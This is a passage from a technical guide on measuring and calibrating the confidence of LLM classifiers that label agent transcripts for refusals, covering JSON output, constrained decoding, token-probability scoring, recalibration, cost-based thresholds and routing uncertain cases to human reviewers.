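The refinement improved the labels but made the scores less useful. The labels scored at 60% are now 83% accurate, so the model is underconfident about them, and low scores no longer separate errors from correct labels as well as they did. The five confident errors remain and now make up a larger share of all errors. A team that had chosen its review policy before the refinement would spend more time reviewing correct labels.

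In practice, refining the prompt would probably change the scores too, because wording affects confidence. A long list of exclusions might lower the scores by introducing reasons for doubt, or it might raise them. Few experiments have tested which happens. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) notes that most automatic prompt optimisers aim to improve accuracy and ignore confidence.

One study did measure stated confidence before and after refinement, although on reasoning tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) had an optimiser revise prompts for GPT-4.1. In each round, the optimiser received a report on the most common kinds of failure, along with the average confidence and the Brier score. The final prompt was chosen partly for its calibration. For comparison, they also ran GEPA with confidence feedback.

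Brier scores fell in nearly every case, but accuracy rose at the same time, and it is possible to estimate how much of the fall that explains. GPT-4.1 started out very close to a model that always writes "100%", whose Brier score equals its error rate. On questions that require combining several documents, its error rate was 44.5% and its Brier score 0.438. If it had gone on writing "100%", the Brier score would have fallen by exactly the gain in accuracy:

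| Task, method and optimiser | Accuracy | Brier score | Fall in Brier score | Fall expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, new method, GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.4% | 0.438 → 0.241 | 0.197 | 0.129 |
| Documents, new method, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5% → 65.8% | 0.438 → 0.326 | 0.112 | 0.103 |
| Documents, GEPA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6% → 66.4% | 0.410 → 0.325 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| Financial and other formulas, new method, GPT-5 | 72.3% → 84.0% | 0.272 → 0.129 | 0.143 | 0.117 |

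With GPT-5 as the optimiser, the confidence scores themselves seem to have improved, particularly on the document questions. For the other two optimisers in the table, nearly all of the fall in the Brier score came from better accuracy. Even the gains with GPT-5 don't show what happens in an ordinary refinement, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave the optimiser information about confidence and rewarded better calibration. The Brier score also doesn't distinguish between confidence scores that rank answers better and scores that are lower overall.

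Comparable measurements on text classifiers are hard to find, so a team has to make its own. It should settle the wording of the confidence request before refining the prompt, then run the old and new prompts on the same validation transcripts. For each prompt, it needs the accuracy, average confidence, number of distinct scores, share of responses with a readable score, and AUROC. If the team chose a cut-off or fitted a recalibration (a correction that turns raw scores into probabilities) under the old prompt, it needs to check it again under the new one.

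This check becomes harder as the classifier improves, because AUROC compares right labels with wrong ones and a good prompt leaves few wrong ones. With 22 errors among 200 transcripts, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the true value could easily be 0.55 or 0.75. The standard error falls to about 0.04 on the held-out test set, which has 56 errors among 400 transcripts.

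## JSON answers and the token probabilities beneath them

A team that classifies thousands of transcripts usually asks the model to answer in JSON, a text format that stores named values so that other programs can read them. For one transcript, the invented classifier might return this:

```json
{
  "label": "refusal",
  "confidence": 95,
  "explanation": "In message 14 the agent declines to run the exploit and goes on to the report."
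}
```

The 95 is ordinary stated confidence, with all the weaknesses described above. But the model also assigned a probability to every token it wrote, including the tokens of the label. Those probabilities often give a better confidence score, if the team can read them.

### What a valid answer guarantees

A program can parse valid JSON into fields without guessing. A team can also supply a schema, which lists the required fields and the values each may take. A schema for the refusal classifier could restrict the label to "refusal", "no refusal" or "unclear", and the confidence to whole numbers from 0 to 100.

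A schema can't check whether the label is right, so the answer above would be just as valid with "no refusal" in the first field. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measured form and content separately when 21 models extracted information from 5,000 texts. Most models scored above 0.95 on the measures of form, but their scores for correct values ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. GPT-5.4 scored 0.999 for valid JSON and 0.825 for correct values. The gap can be much wider on long documents. In one subject area of *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDF files, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed. A refusal label is much simpler than these outputs, but a parser can't detect errors in it either.

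The schema guarantees a confidence score between 0 and 100, but the model still generates that number as text, so the schema doesn't make it a frequency of correct answers either.

Nothing in the format ensures that the explanation describes how the model chose the label, though it may read that way. In this example the model wrote the label first, so the explanation can't have influenced it. People can still use the explanation to check the label if it cites message numbers, as CAISI's reviewers did. The default prompt in *LLM Scanner*, Meridian Labs' guide to one part of Inspect Scout, includes an instruction to cite message numbers.

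### How constrained decoding works

A model that has only been asked for JSON may still add a greeting, leave out a bracket or invent a label. Constrained decoding prevents this by restricting the tokens the model may write. At each position:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
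4. The program picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the answer and moves to the next position.

If *Aₜ* is the set of allowed tokens at position *t*, the new probabilities are

$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[y_t \in A_t]}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \sum_{a \in A_t} p_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses the term feasible mass, written αₜ, for the probability that the model would have written an allowed token without masking. Masking changes very little when αₜ is close to 1, but when it is close to 0, masking forces the model to write something it was very unlikely to write.

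Masking can also change which valid answer the model gives, because it blocks tokens that can't lead to a valid answer but doesn't account for how likely the model is to finish that answer. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the open model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and it gave one about 90% of the time. When they allowed only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and the mask allowed both. But after starting with 0, it had to write 00000, which it would hardly ever have written without the mask.

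Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, calculate the size of the effect for a model that assigns equal probability to all strings of five digits. The same rule allows 17 strings, so each should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

Something similar can happen with labels. Suppose the invented classifier's allowed labels are "refusal" and "no refusal". On one transcript, it would start its label with "refusal" 45% of the time and with "no" 55% of the time. After "no", it would continue with "refusal" only 40% of the time, and otherwise the full label would be something like "no clear answer".

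| Invented probabilities | No constraint | Masking | Valid answers only, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 45% | 45% | 67% |
| "no refusal" | 22% | 55% | 33% |
| Any other answer | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Of the valid answers, the model gives "refusal" twice the probability of "no refusal". But masking makes "no refusal" the more likely label, because it receives all the probability the model had given to "no clear answer".

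Researchers have developed corrections for long outputs such as code. Park and colleagues' method learns from repeated samples how often each beginning leads to a valid ending, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict the correction, which adds at most 25% to the running time of masking. A classifier with a short list of labels needs neither method, because a program can compute the probability of each complete label and rescale these probabilities, which gives the last column of the table directly.

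### Whether JSON lowers accuracy

Several recent papers have tested whether JSON makes models less accurate, mostly on mathematics, science and logic tasks, and they disagree about what causes the loss. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. On average across six open models and four formats, including JSON, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and masking by 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse with three open models. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7, while masking lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

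Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, think that much of the apparent harm comes from unfair comparisons, in which the constrained model also received a different prompt or had to answer in a different format. When they kept the prompt and format the same, masking matched or improved accuracy in their tests of open models. They also give a proof. If the right answer *y*\* is valid and the reasoning before it is fixed, its probability under masking is

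$$q(y^* \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y^* \mid x)}{\prod_t \alpha_t} \;\geq\; p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

because each αₜ is at most 1.

This is compatible with Park and colleagues' result. In the table above, suppose "refusal" is correct. Masking leaves its probability at 45%, as the proof requires, but raises the wrong label from 22% to 55%. An invalid answer counts as an error in the proof, so turning "no clear answer" into a wrong label adds no error. But a team that would have sent the invalid answer to a person loses the chance to do so.

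Newer hosted models seem to have less trouble with formats. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano were slightly more accurate on average when asked for a format, though the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. How the format is requested also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), long JSON instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard maths problems by 26 points, while the provider's own JSON mode lowered it by 9, which could be due to chance. Letting the model solve the problem before formatting the answer recovered 87% of the loss.

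Labelling a text takes less reasoning than solving a maths problem, so the output format has less to disrupt. Cook and Song compared formats on text classification without written reasoning. Average accuracy was 72.4% with a plain label, 72.3% with JSON and 71.5% with JSON under masking. Small models were less stable. On a fact-checking task, masking the JSON output of Gemma 4 E2B changed 1.0% of the labels from wrong to right and 7.6% from right to wrong. For Gemma 4 31B, the largest model in that family, both figures were about 0.1%. A team that uses a small model should therefore run its validation set with and without masking.

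### The order of the fields

A model writes its answer from left to right, and each field becomes part of the text that determines the next one. If it writes the label *ℓ*, then the confidence *c*, then the explanation *e*, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p_\theta(\ell, c, e \mid x) = p_\theta(\ell \mid x)\; p_\theta(c \mid x, \ell)\; p_\theta(e \mid x, \ell, c)$$

The label depends only on the prompt and transcript, but the explanation also depends on the label and the confidence score. A model that has written "refusal" and "95" is therefore likely to justify a high-confidence refusal label, whatever the transcript contains.

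If the confidence comes first, the model has to rate a label it hasn't written yet. Cook and Song tested both orders on eleven models. Average AUROC was 0.618 with the confidence first and 0.658 with the label first, and all eleven models did better with the label first. Accuracy and ECE hardly changed.

Putting the explanation first lets the model work through the transcript before it commits to a label. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested LLMs that compare the quality of answers and found that most judged easy cases less consistently when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first. Results on hard cases were mixed, and a few of the best models did slightly better without explaining first.

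For a refusal classifier, the most sensible order is probably explanation, label, confidence, but it is easy to get a different order by accident. Meridian Labs' default prompt puts the explanation first and the answer on the last line, but a JSON example in the same guide lists the category before the reason. Some researchers ask for the label first on purpose. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has one prompt that includes the instruction "Generate the binary verdict before the explanation." Teams that want a particular order should state it in the prompt and check some raw answers to see whether the model follows it.

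### Failures that raise no error

**Unreadable answers.** JSON mode doesn't always produce valid JSON. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) used it with 26 models and still found answers that were cut off or had remarks mixed into them. Many programs record a default label for such an answer. Suppose that 8 of the invented classifier's 20 false negatives on the test set were unreadable answers recorded as "no refusal". The team might spend days revising its definition of refusal to fix errors caused by invalid JSON. Among the 92 refusals with a readable answer, recall would be 80/92, or 87%.

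Cook and Song counted these cases as wrong answers. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which uses an LLM to grade answers about network security, retried up to three times and then left the item out of the average. Leaving items out can overstate a classifier's performance if output fails most often on the longest and hardest transcripts. The study of small models recorded output failure as a separate outcome, which is the safest choice because readers can then calculate the result either way.

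**Changing the prompt can break the answer parser.** Karmakar and Chatterjee scored five small models on multiple-choice science questions by reading the first character of each answer. With most prompts, average accuracy was 79.6%. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, it fell to 14.2%, worse than guessing, because the answers began with words such as "The" or "Looking". When they searched the same answers for phrases like "the correct answer is" instead, accuracy rose to 75.5%. A sudden drop after a prompt change is a good reason to read some raw answers before concluding that the new prompt is worse.

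Cook and Song's default of 100% for missing confidence scores is reasonable in an experiment, because it penalises the method for omitting them. In a working system it would be a bad default, because labels without scores would pass every confidence check and never reach a reviewer. It is better to store an empty value and send those transcripts to a person.

A constrained model must output an allowed label even if it would otherwise have called the transcript unclear or declined to process it because it was about hacking. Suppose the model puts 99% of its probability on words such as "I can't", 0.9% on "refusal" and 0.1% on "no refusal". Rescaling the two labels to sum to 100% gives "refusal" a probability of 90%, which looks confident.

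The choice between raw and rescaled probabilities can substantially change a calibration result. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two figures differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on film reviews, ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. A team that uses rescaled probabilities should also store the feasible mass at the label, so that it can find transcripts where the model favored output the schema doesn't allow. Adding "unclear" to the schema gives the model a valid way to express doubt, but the model, like human annotators, needs a rule for when to use it.

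*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested hosted models with schemas that people had written for real tasks. Providers rejected some schemas, most often because they were too large or used unsupported features, and the test program then retried with plain JSON mode, which doesn't enforce the schema. This fallback keeps a system running, but labels outside the permitted list can appear again. Rate limits triggered the same fallback, and an earlier report of the test wrongly put the share of rejected schemas at 62%. Recording the reason for each fallback would have prevented that mistake.

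### Scoring a label by its tokens

The simplest way to get a score from token probabilities is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each label. For a label *y* with *n* tokens, programs usually add logarithms instead, which avoids very small numbers, and then rescale over all the permitted labels:

$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad \hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y')}}$$

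The classifier returns the label with the highest *p̂*, and that value is its confidence.

Long labels tend to get low products because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. One correction divides *s*(*y*) by *n*, which gives each label's average score per token. A gentler one, which Google researchers developed for machine translation, divides it by ((5 + *n*)/6)^0.6. Cook and Song also propose scoring only the tokens at which the permitted labels diverge. For instance, only "refusal" can follow "no", so the program skips the token "refusal". On the three datasets with the most labels, this reduced decoding steps by 88% to 96%.

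The choice can decide the label. These are the results for the earlier invented transcript, where "refusal" is one token with probability 0.45 and "no refusal" is two tokens with probabilities 0.55 and 0.40 (leaving aside the token that ends the answer):

| Scoring rule | "refusal" | "no refusal" |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all tokens | 67% | 33% |
| Average per token | 49% | 51% |
| Google's correction | 64% | 36% |
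| Product of diverging tokens only | 45% | 55% |

The first rule gives the model's own probabilities, restricted to valid labels. The last gives the same result as masking.

P(True) works differently. The model first labels the text in the usual way. A second prompt then shows it the text and the label and asks whether the label is correct, and the program reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

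$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p_\theta(\text{True})}{p_\theta(\text{True}) + p_\theta(\text{False})}$$

P(True) needs a second call for every text but leaves the label unchanged. In Cook and Song's version, the prompt attributes the label to an annotator.

Repeated sampling needs no token probabilities. The program runs the same prompt several times with some randomness, takes the most common label and uses its share of the answers as the confidence. If 8 of 10 answers are "refusal", the confidence is 80%.

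### How the methods compare

Cook and Song tested all of these methods on eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their five datasets covered banking queries (77 labels), requests to a virtual assistant (151), newsgroup topics (20), the sentiment of film reviews (5) and fact-checking (3). They used one prompt for each combination of method and dataset, and no written reasoning. The averages below leave out the two smallest Llama models, whose accuracy was far lower:

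| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage before the label, JSON | 71.9% | 0.618 | 0.217 | 0.241 |
| Percentage after the label, JSON | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Verbal scale after the label, JSON | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Ten samples | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| P(True) | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Product of all tokens | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
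| Average per diverging token | 72.3% | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| Single-letter labels, token probability | 66.7% | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

Token probabilities separated right labels from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. For all eleven models, the product of all token probabilities had a higher AUROC than the percentage stated after the label. The gap was largest for Qwen 3.5 4B, whose stated percentages scored 0.531, barely above chance, while its token probabilities scored 0.786. For Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, stated percentages scored 0.688 and token probabilities 0.763.

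The product of the token probabilities did no better on ECE than the stated percentages. It ranked the labels well, but its values were still too high. A team with some labelled data can correct this by fitting a function that lowers the scores and keeps their order, but that can't repair scores that contain no information about errors.

The verbal scale had the best ECE, but part of that may come from how Cook and Song converted words to numbers. The model chose one of five phrases, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which they counted as 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A model that wrote "Very confident" on nearly every text would have a low ECE because 80% is close to the average accuracy of 72%. The verbal scale had a lower AUROC than the percentages did.

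Repeated sampling did worst, although Miao Xiong and colleagues had found agreement between samples more informative than stated confidence. A likely reason is that Cook and Song drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens more likely still. If a model gives one of two single-token labels a probability of 80%, that temperature raises it to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. All ten samples would then agree more than half of the time, giving a confidence score of 100%. Cook and Song acknowledge that a higher temperature or more samples might have done better.

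Length correction had little effect on plain labels but could reduce accuracy in JSON. Scoring by the average token probability lowered the accuracy of Gemma 4 E4B from 71.5% to 50.8%, while scoring only the tokens where the answers diverge avoided this drop. Multiplying the probabilities of all tokens gave almost the same results on average as using the step-by-step probabilities under masking, so the distortion that Park and colleagues describe was probably small on these datasets. It is still worth checking for when labels begin with common words like "no".

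Single-letter answers, such as "A" for refusal and "B" for no refusal, are attractive because the program needs the probability of only one token. Cook and Song found that letters lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average, probably because the model has to match each letter to its meaning. The loss was under 1 point for Gemma 4 31B and about 9 points for Gemma 4 E2B. AUROC stayed high, so letters may be acceptable with a strong model and a short list of answers. Meridian Labs' tool uses letters for answers chosen from a list, so their effect is worth testing there.

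The experiment also included Jev 1.13.0, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for every label. It had an accuracy of 78.8%, an AUROC of 0.801 and an ECE of 0.086. With token scoring, Qwen 3.5 9B matched Jev's AUROC, and Gemma 4 31B was slightly more accurate, but no combination of model and method beat Jev on both accuracy and AUROC.

None of the five datasets resembles long agent transcripts, and all are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Each method was tested with only one prompt, so some of the smaller differences could come from prompt wording. Wording is unlikely to explain the advantage of token probabilities over stated confidence, which is large and consistent. But at an AUROC of 0.76, many wrong labels still get higher scores than right ones.

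### When token probabilities are missing or uninformative

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its token probabilities. Users of hosted models depend on what the provider returns, and this can differ between models from the same company. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, noted that OpenAI's interface made them available at the time but that nothing guaranteed it would continue. A team should check the documentation for the exact model it plans to use, and answer three questions before building anything on these scores:

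- Does the interface return probabilities for tokens the model didn't write? Without them, a program can score only the chosen label.
- How many alternatives does it return at each position? A label outside the most likely few has no score.
- Does it report the probabilities before or after masking? After masking, the feasible mass is lost.

Written reasoning causes a different problem, which is that once a model has written "so the agent declined this step", the next label is almost certain to be "refusal", however doubtful the case was at first. Reddy and colleagues show this with one example, a simple equation whose answer is 14. Under constrained decoding alone, the model gave the wrong answer 27 a probability of 0.46 and spread the rest over other numbers. After writing a free draft, it gave 14 a probability of 1.0. The draft helped the model find the right answer, but a mistaken draft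 could make a wrong answer look just as certain.

The doubt lies in which reasoning the model happens to write. If *r* stands for the reasoning, the probability of a label is

$$p_\theta(\ell \mid x) = \sum_{r} p_\theta(r \mid x)\; p_\theta(\ell \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the invented classifier concludes "refusal" in 70% of its runs on a transcript and "no refusal" in the other 30%, and that each conclusion makes the matching label 99% likely. The overall probability of "refusal" is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%, but any single run would show 99% for the label it reached.

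Repeated sampling can recover the 70% if the program samples the reasoning afresh each time. It could therefore be more useful for models that reason than it was in Cook and Song's experiment, though it requires several full answers per transcript. It takes less compute to have the model label each transcript once with reasoning and once without, and use the token probability from the run without reasoning as the score. This may work less well if the two labels often differ, since the score then describes a decision the team isn't using. Published tests of these options on text classification are scarce, so a team would have to compare their AUROC on its own validation set.

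### Ranking texts by comparison

Yoon and colleagues avoid confidence scores altogether by asking the model to compare texts. For the refusal classifier, the prompt would show two transcripts and ask which is more likely to contain a refusal. Each transcript has a rating, as chess players do, and the result of each comparison changes it:

$$e_A' = e_A + 32\left(w - \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_B - e_A)/400}}\right)$$

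Here *e_A* and *e_B* are the ratings before the comparison, and *w* is 1 if transcript A wins and 0 if it loses. If both transcripts start at 1,000, the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. After enough rounds, the team can rank the whole set by rating and flag transcripts above a chosen cut-off.

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on judging whether sentences are grammatical and whether medical abstracts support a claim. Compared with asking for labels directly, it raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.895 to 0.910 on the first task and from 0.701 to 0.753 on the second. The small model Llama-3.2-3B gained more, from 0.671 to 0.866 and from 0.502 to 0.667. These gains are probably too high, because Yoon and colleagues chose the best round and cut-off using the same examples on which they measured F1. Their AUROC values, between 0.83 and 0.93, measure how well the ratings separate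 the two categories, so they can't be compared with Cook and Song's.

The ratings levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds. Each round includes every text once, so the model must read each transcript 10 to 20 times, which is expensive when transcripts run to many pages. A new transcript also has no rating until the model has compared it with others. The method therefore suits a fixed set of short texts better than a steady stream of agent transcripts, unless the team uses it only to rank the few hundred cases that are hardest for its classifier.

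## Setting thresholds and correcting results for remaining errors

The invented team has frozen its prompt. On the held-out test set, the classifier caught 80% of refusals and wrongly flagged 12% of the other transcripts. The team now runs it on 10,000 new transcripts, of which 5% contain a refusal. If both rates stay the same, the results will be:

| Invented results | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
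|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **No refusal** | 1,140 | 8,360 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 1,540 | 8,460 | 10,000 |

Precision is 400/1,540, or 26%, compared with 69% on the test set. The classifier's error rates are the same on both datasets, but the test set had 3 other transcripts for every refusal and the new data have 19, so false alarms now outnumber correct flags. If the team reported the flagged share, 15.4%, as the refusal rate, its figure would be about three times the true one.

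The team has to decide which flags to act on and which labels people should check. It also needs a better estimate of the number of refusals.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Recalibration uses labelled examples to fit a function that turns a raw score *c* into an estimate of how likely the model's label is to be right. The raw score can be a stated percentage or a token probability. The formulas below use logit(*c*) = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which maps values between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, and its inverse σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

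**Temperature scaling** has one adjustable number, *T*:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. The invented model's score of 95% has a logit of 2.94, and dividing that logit by a *T* of 1.62 lowers the score to 86%.

**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression with a slope *a* and an offset *b*:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

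**Isotonic regression** assumes no particular curve. It finds the function *f* that never falls as the score rises and comes closest to the outcomes *yᵢ*, which are 1 for right labels and 0 for wrong ones:

$$\min_f \sum_i \bigl(f(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c_i) \le f(c_j) \text{ whenever } c_i \le c_j$$

Suppose labels with scores of 80%, 90% and 95% are right 75%, 70% and 90% of the time, with equally many labels at each score. Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases as the score rises, so it assigns the first two groups their average accuracy, 72.5%, and leaves the third at 90%.

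More flexible methods need more labelled data. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured this with Laya, a small classifier that returns a probability for each option. They grouped 1,065 questions by type and number of options and fitted each method separately to each group. Temperature scaling was close to its best result with 10 labelled examples per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 to do comparably well, and isotonic regression needed about 80. With 320 per group, Platt scaling did best.

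These numbers are rough minimums, since they come from one model and LLM-labelled synthetic texts. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), 50 labelled examples substantially reduced calibration error on maths questions, although some datasets needed more for a stable improvement. A few hundred would be safer for a classifier whose errors are rare.

Temperature scaling cannot bring a stated confidence score from above 50% to below it, because a score above 50% has a positive logit, which stays positive when divided by *T*. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows that if every score is above 50% and accuracy *a* is below 50%, ECE must stay above 0.5 − *a* at any temperature. Shen tested eleven small models on two sets of questions, fitting each method to 200 examples. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science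 questions right. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) contains both kinds of case for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B:

| Questions | Raw ECE | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |

On MMLU, where the raw scores were less extreme, temperature scaling did as well as Platt scaling. The refusal classifier is more like the PopQA case, because only 26% of its "refusal" labels are right on the new data. No temperature can lower a 95% confidence score to 26%, so Platt scaling is the better default.

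### What a better scale can't fix

Recalibrating with a function that always rises changes the scores but not their order, so any cut-off on the new scores keeps exactly the same labels as some cut-off on the old ones. Shen uses this to prove that AUROC and the trade-off between labels kept and errors made stay the same. Platt scaling always rises when its slope *a* is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's fits. Isotonic regression can't move a low score above a higher one, but it can create ties, which can shift AUROC slightly and leave a team with few cut-offs to choose from. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct scores from 20.2 to 5.3.

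Recalibration therefore turns the invented model's constant 95% into a constant 86%, the model's accuracy on the test set. Like the constant 77.5% in the earlier example, this score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find errors, so the choice of raw score matters more than the choice of recalibration method. Cook and Song found a gap in AUROC between stated percentages and token probabilities, and recalibrating the percentages could not have closed it.

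When every confidence score is the same, the team can make the scores more useful by fitting a separate score for each label. On the test set, 80 of 116 "refusal" labels were right (69%), as were 264 of 284 "no refusal" labels (93%). Using these percentages as the scores raises AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.71. This is consistent with Shen's proof, because the new score depends on the label as well as on the old score.

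Khan and Misri found that fitting a separate temperature to each group of questions made a large difference. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so overall ECE was 0.073. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised it to 0.173. Fitting one to each group lowered the average of the groups' ECEs from 0.143 to 0.073.

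### When to fit the scores again

A recalibration function maps each score to how often labels with that score were right for one prompt, one model and one collection of texts, and a change in any of these can make it wrong. In the earlier invented example, new rules raised the accuracy of labels with a 60% score from 60% to 83%. A function fitted before the revision would still estimate their accuracy at 60%.

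A change of data can matter just as much. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found that the best temperature was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions built around common misconceptions. Khan and Misri fitted temperatures to 33 versions of Laya. Calibration improved in 31 of them when the test questions came from the same mixture as the fitting data, but in only 21 when the questions came from a set not used for fitting.

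Prevalence changes the probabilities too, even if the classifier makes errors at the same rates. Let *p* be the probability that a transcript contains a refusal, estimated on data with prevalence π. If prevalence changes to π′ and the texts within each category stay alike, the new probability *p*′ follows from

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The test set has a prevalence of 25% and the new data 5%, so the last factor is (1/19)/(1/3), or about 0.16. A flagged transcript in the test set had odds of 80 to 36, or 2.22, of being a refusal. Multiplying by 0.16 gives odds of 0.35, or a probability of 26%, which matches the precision in the first table. A team that fits its scores on a set enriched with refusals has to make this adjustment, or every "refusal" label will look far more reliable than it is.

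Guo and colleagues note that the fit can use the same validation set as other choices. If the team also used that set to choose among many prompts, the fitted probabilities will probably be a little too high, so the team should check them on the held-out test set.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

Once the scores are probabilities, the cost of each kind of error determines the threshold. Let *C*_FP be the cost of a false positive and *C*_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging a transcript with probability *p* of containing a refusal costs (1 − *p*)*C*_FP on average, and leaving it unflagged costs *pC*_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

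$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of a refusal, so a "no refusal" label that is 93% likely to be right counts as *p* = 7%.

Suppose a false alarm costs one unit, perhaps five minutes of someone's time. On the new data, 26% of flagged transcripts contain a refusal, as do 100 of the 8,460 unflagged ones, or 1.2%. The last three columns of this table give the total cost of three policies:

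| Cost of a missed refusal | Threshold | Follow the classifier | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 33% | 1,340 | 1,000 | 9,500 |
| 10 units | 9% | 2,140 | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| 100 units | 1% | 11,140 | 50,000 | 9,500 |

If a missed refusal is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the classifier's flags aren't worth acting on, because 26% is below the threshold of 33%. If it is ten times as bad, they are clearly worth acting on. If it is a hundred times as bad, even an unflagged transcript is risky enough to read, so the classifier saves no work. If scores varied more within each label, the team could find a better cut-off between these extremes. The raw "95%" is above every threshold in the table, so a team relying on it would act on flags even in the first case.

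### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many teams find it easier to set a maximum error rate than to put a price on errors. They accept labels above a confidence cut-off and send the rest to people. Khan and Misri tried this on Laya with a target of 10% errors:

| Scores and cut-off | Labels accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, one cut-off | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Recalibrated scores, one cut-off | 46.3% | 10.5% |
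| Original scores, a cut-off for each group | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Most of the benefit came from treating the groups separately, which doesn't require recalibration. For the refusal classifier, that would mean using one cut-off for "refusal" and another for "no refusal".

A cut-off that meets the target on a small labelled set may miss it on new data. Shen therefore requires an upper confidence limit on the error rate to be below the target, and makes the limit stricter to account for trying many cut-offs. This takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of accepted labels are wrong, a team needs to check 29 accepted labels and find no errors, or 57 if it chose the cut-off from 20 candidates.

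Only three of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task had an acceptable cut-off with 200 labelled questions and a limit of 20% errors, and none did with a limit of 10%. The models were small and their confidence scores did not separate wrong answers from right ones well, so a stronger classifier should do better. The guarantee on the error rate covers only new cases that resemble the labelled ones.

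### Confident mistakes and random audits

Choosing which transcripts to review by confidence score misses confident errors. Suppose the invented team's scores now vary, and the team reads every flagged transcript and every unflagged one that scores below 80%. If 70 of the 100 missed refusals score above 80%, nobody reads them. The team catches every refusal in the transcripts it does read, so the review gives no sign that the other 70 exist. Such scores are plausible because the models in the earlier experiment were confident in their wrong answers about causal links.

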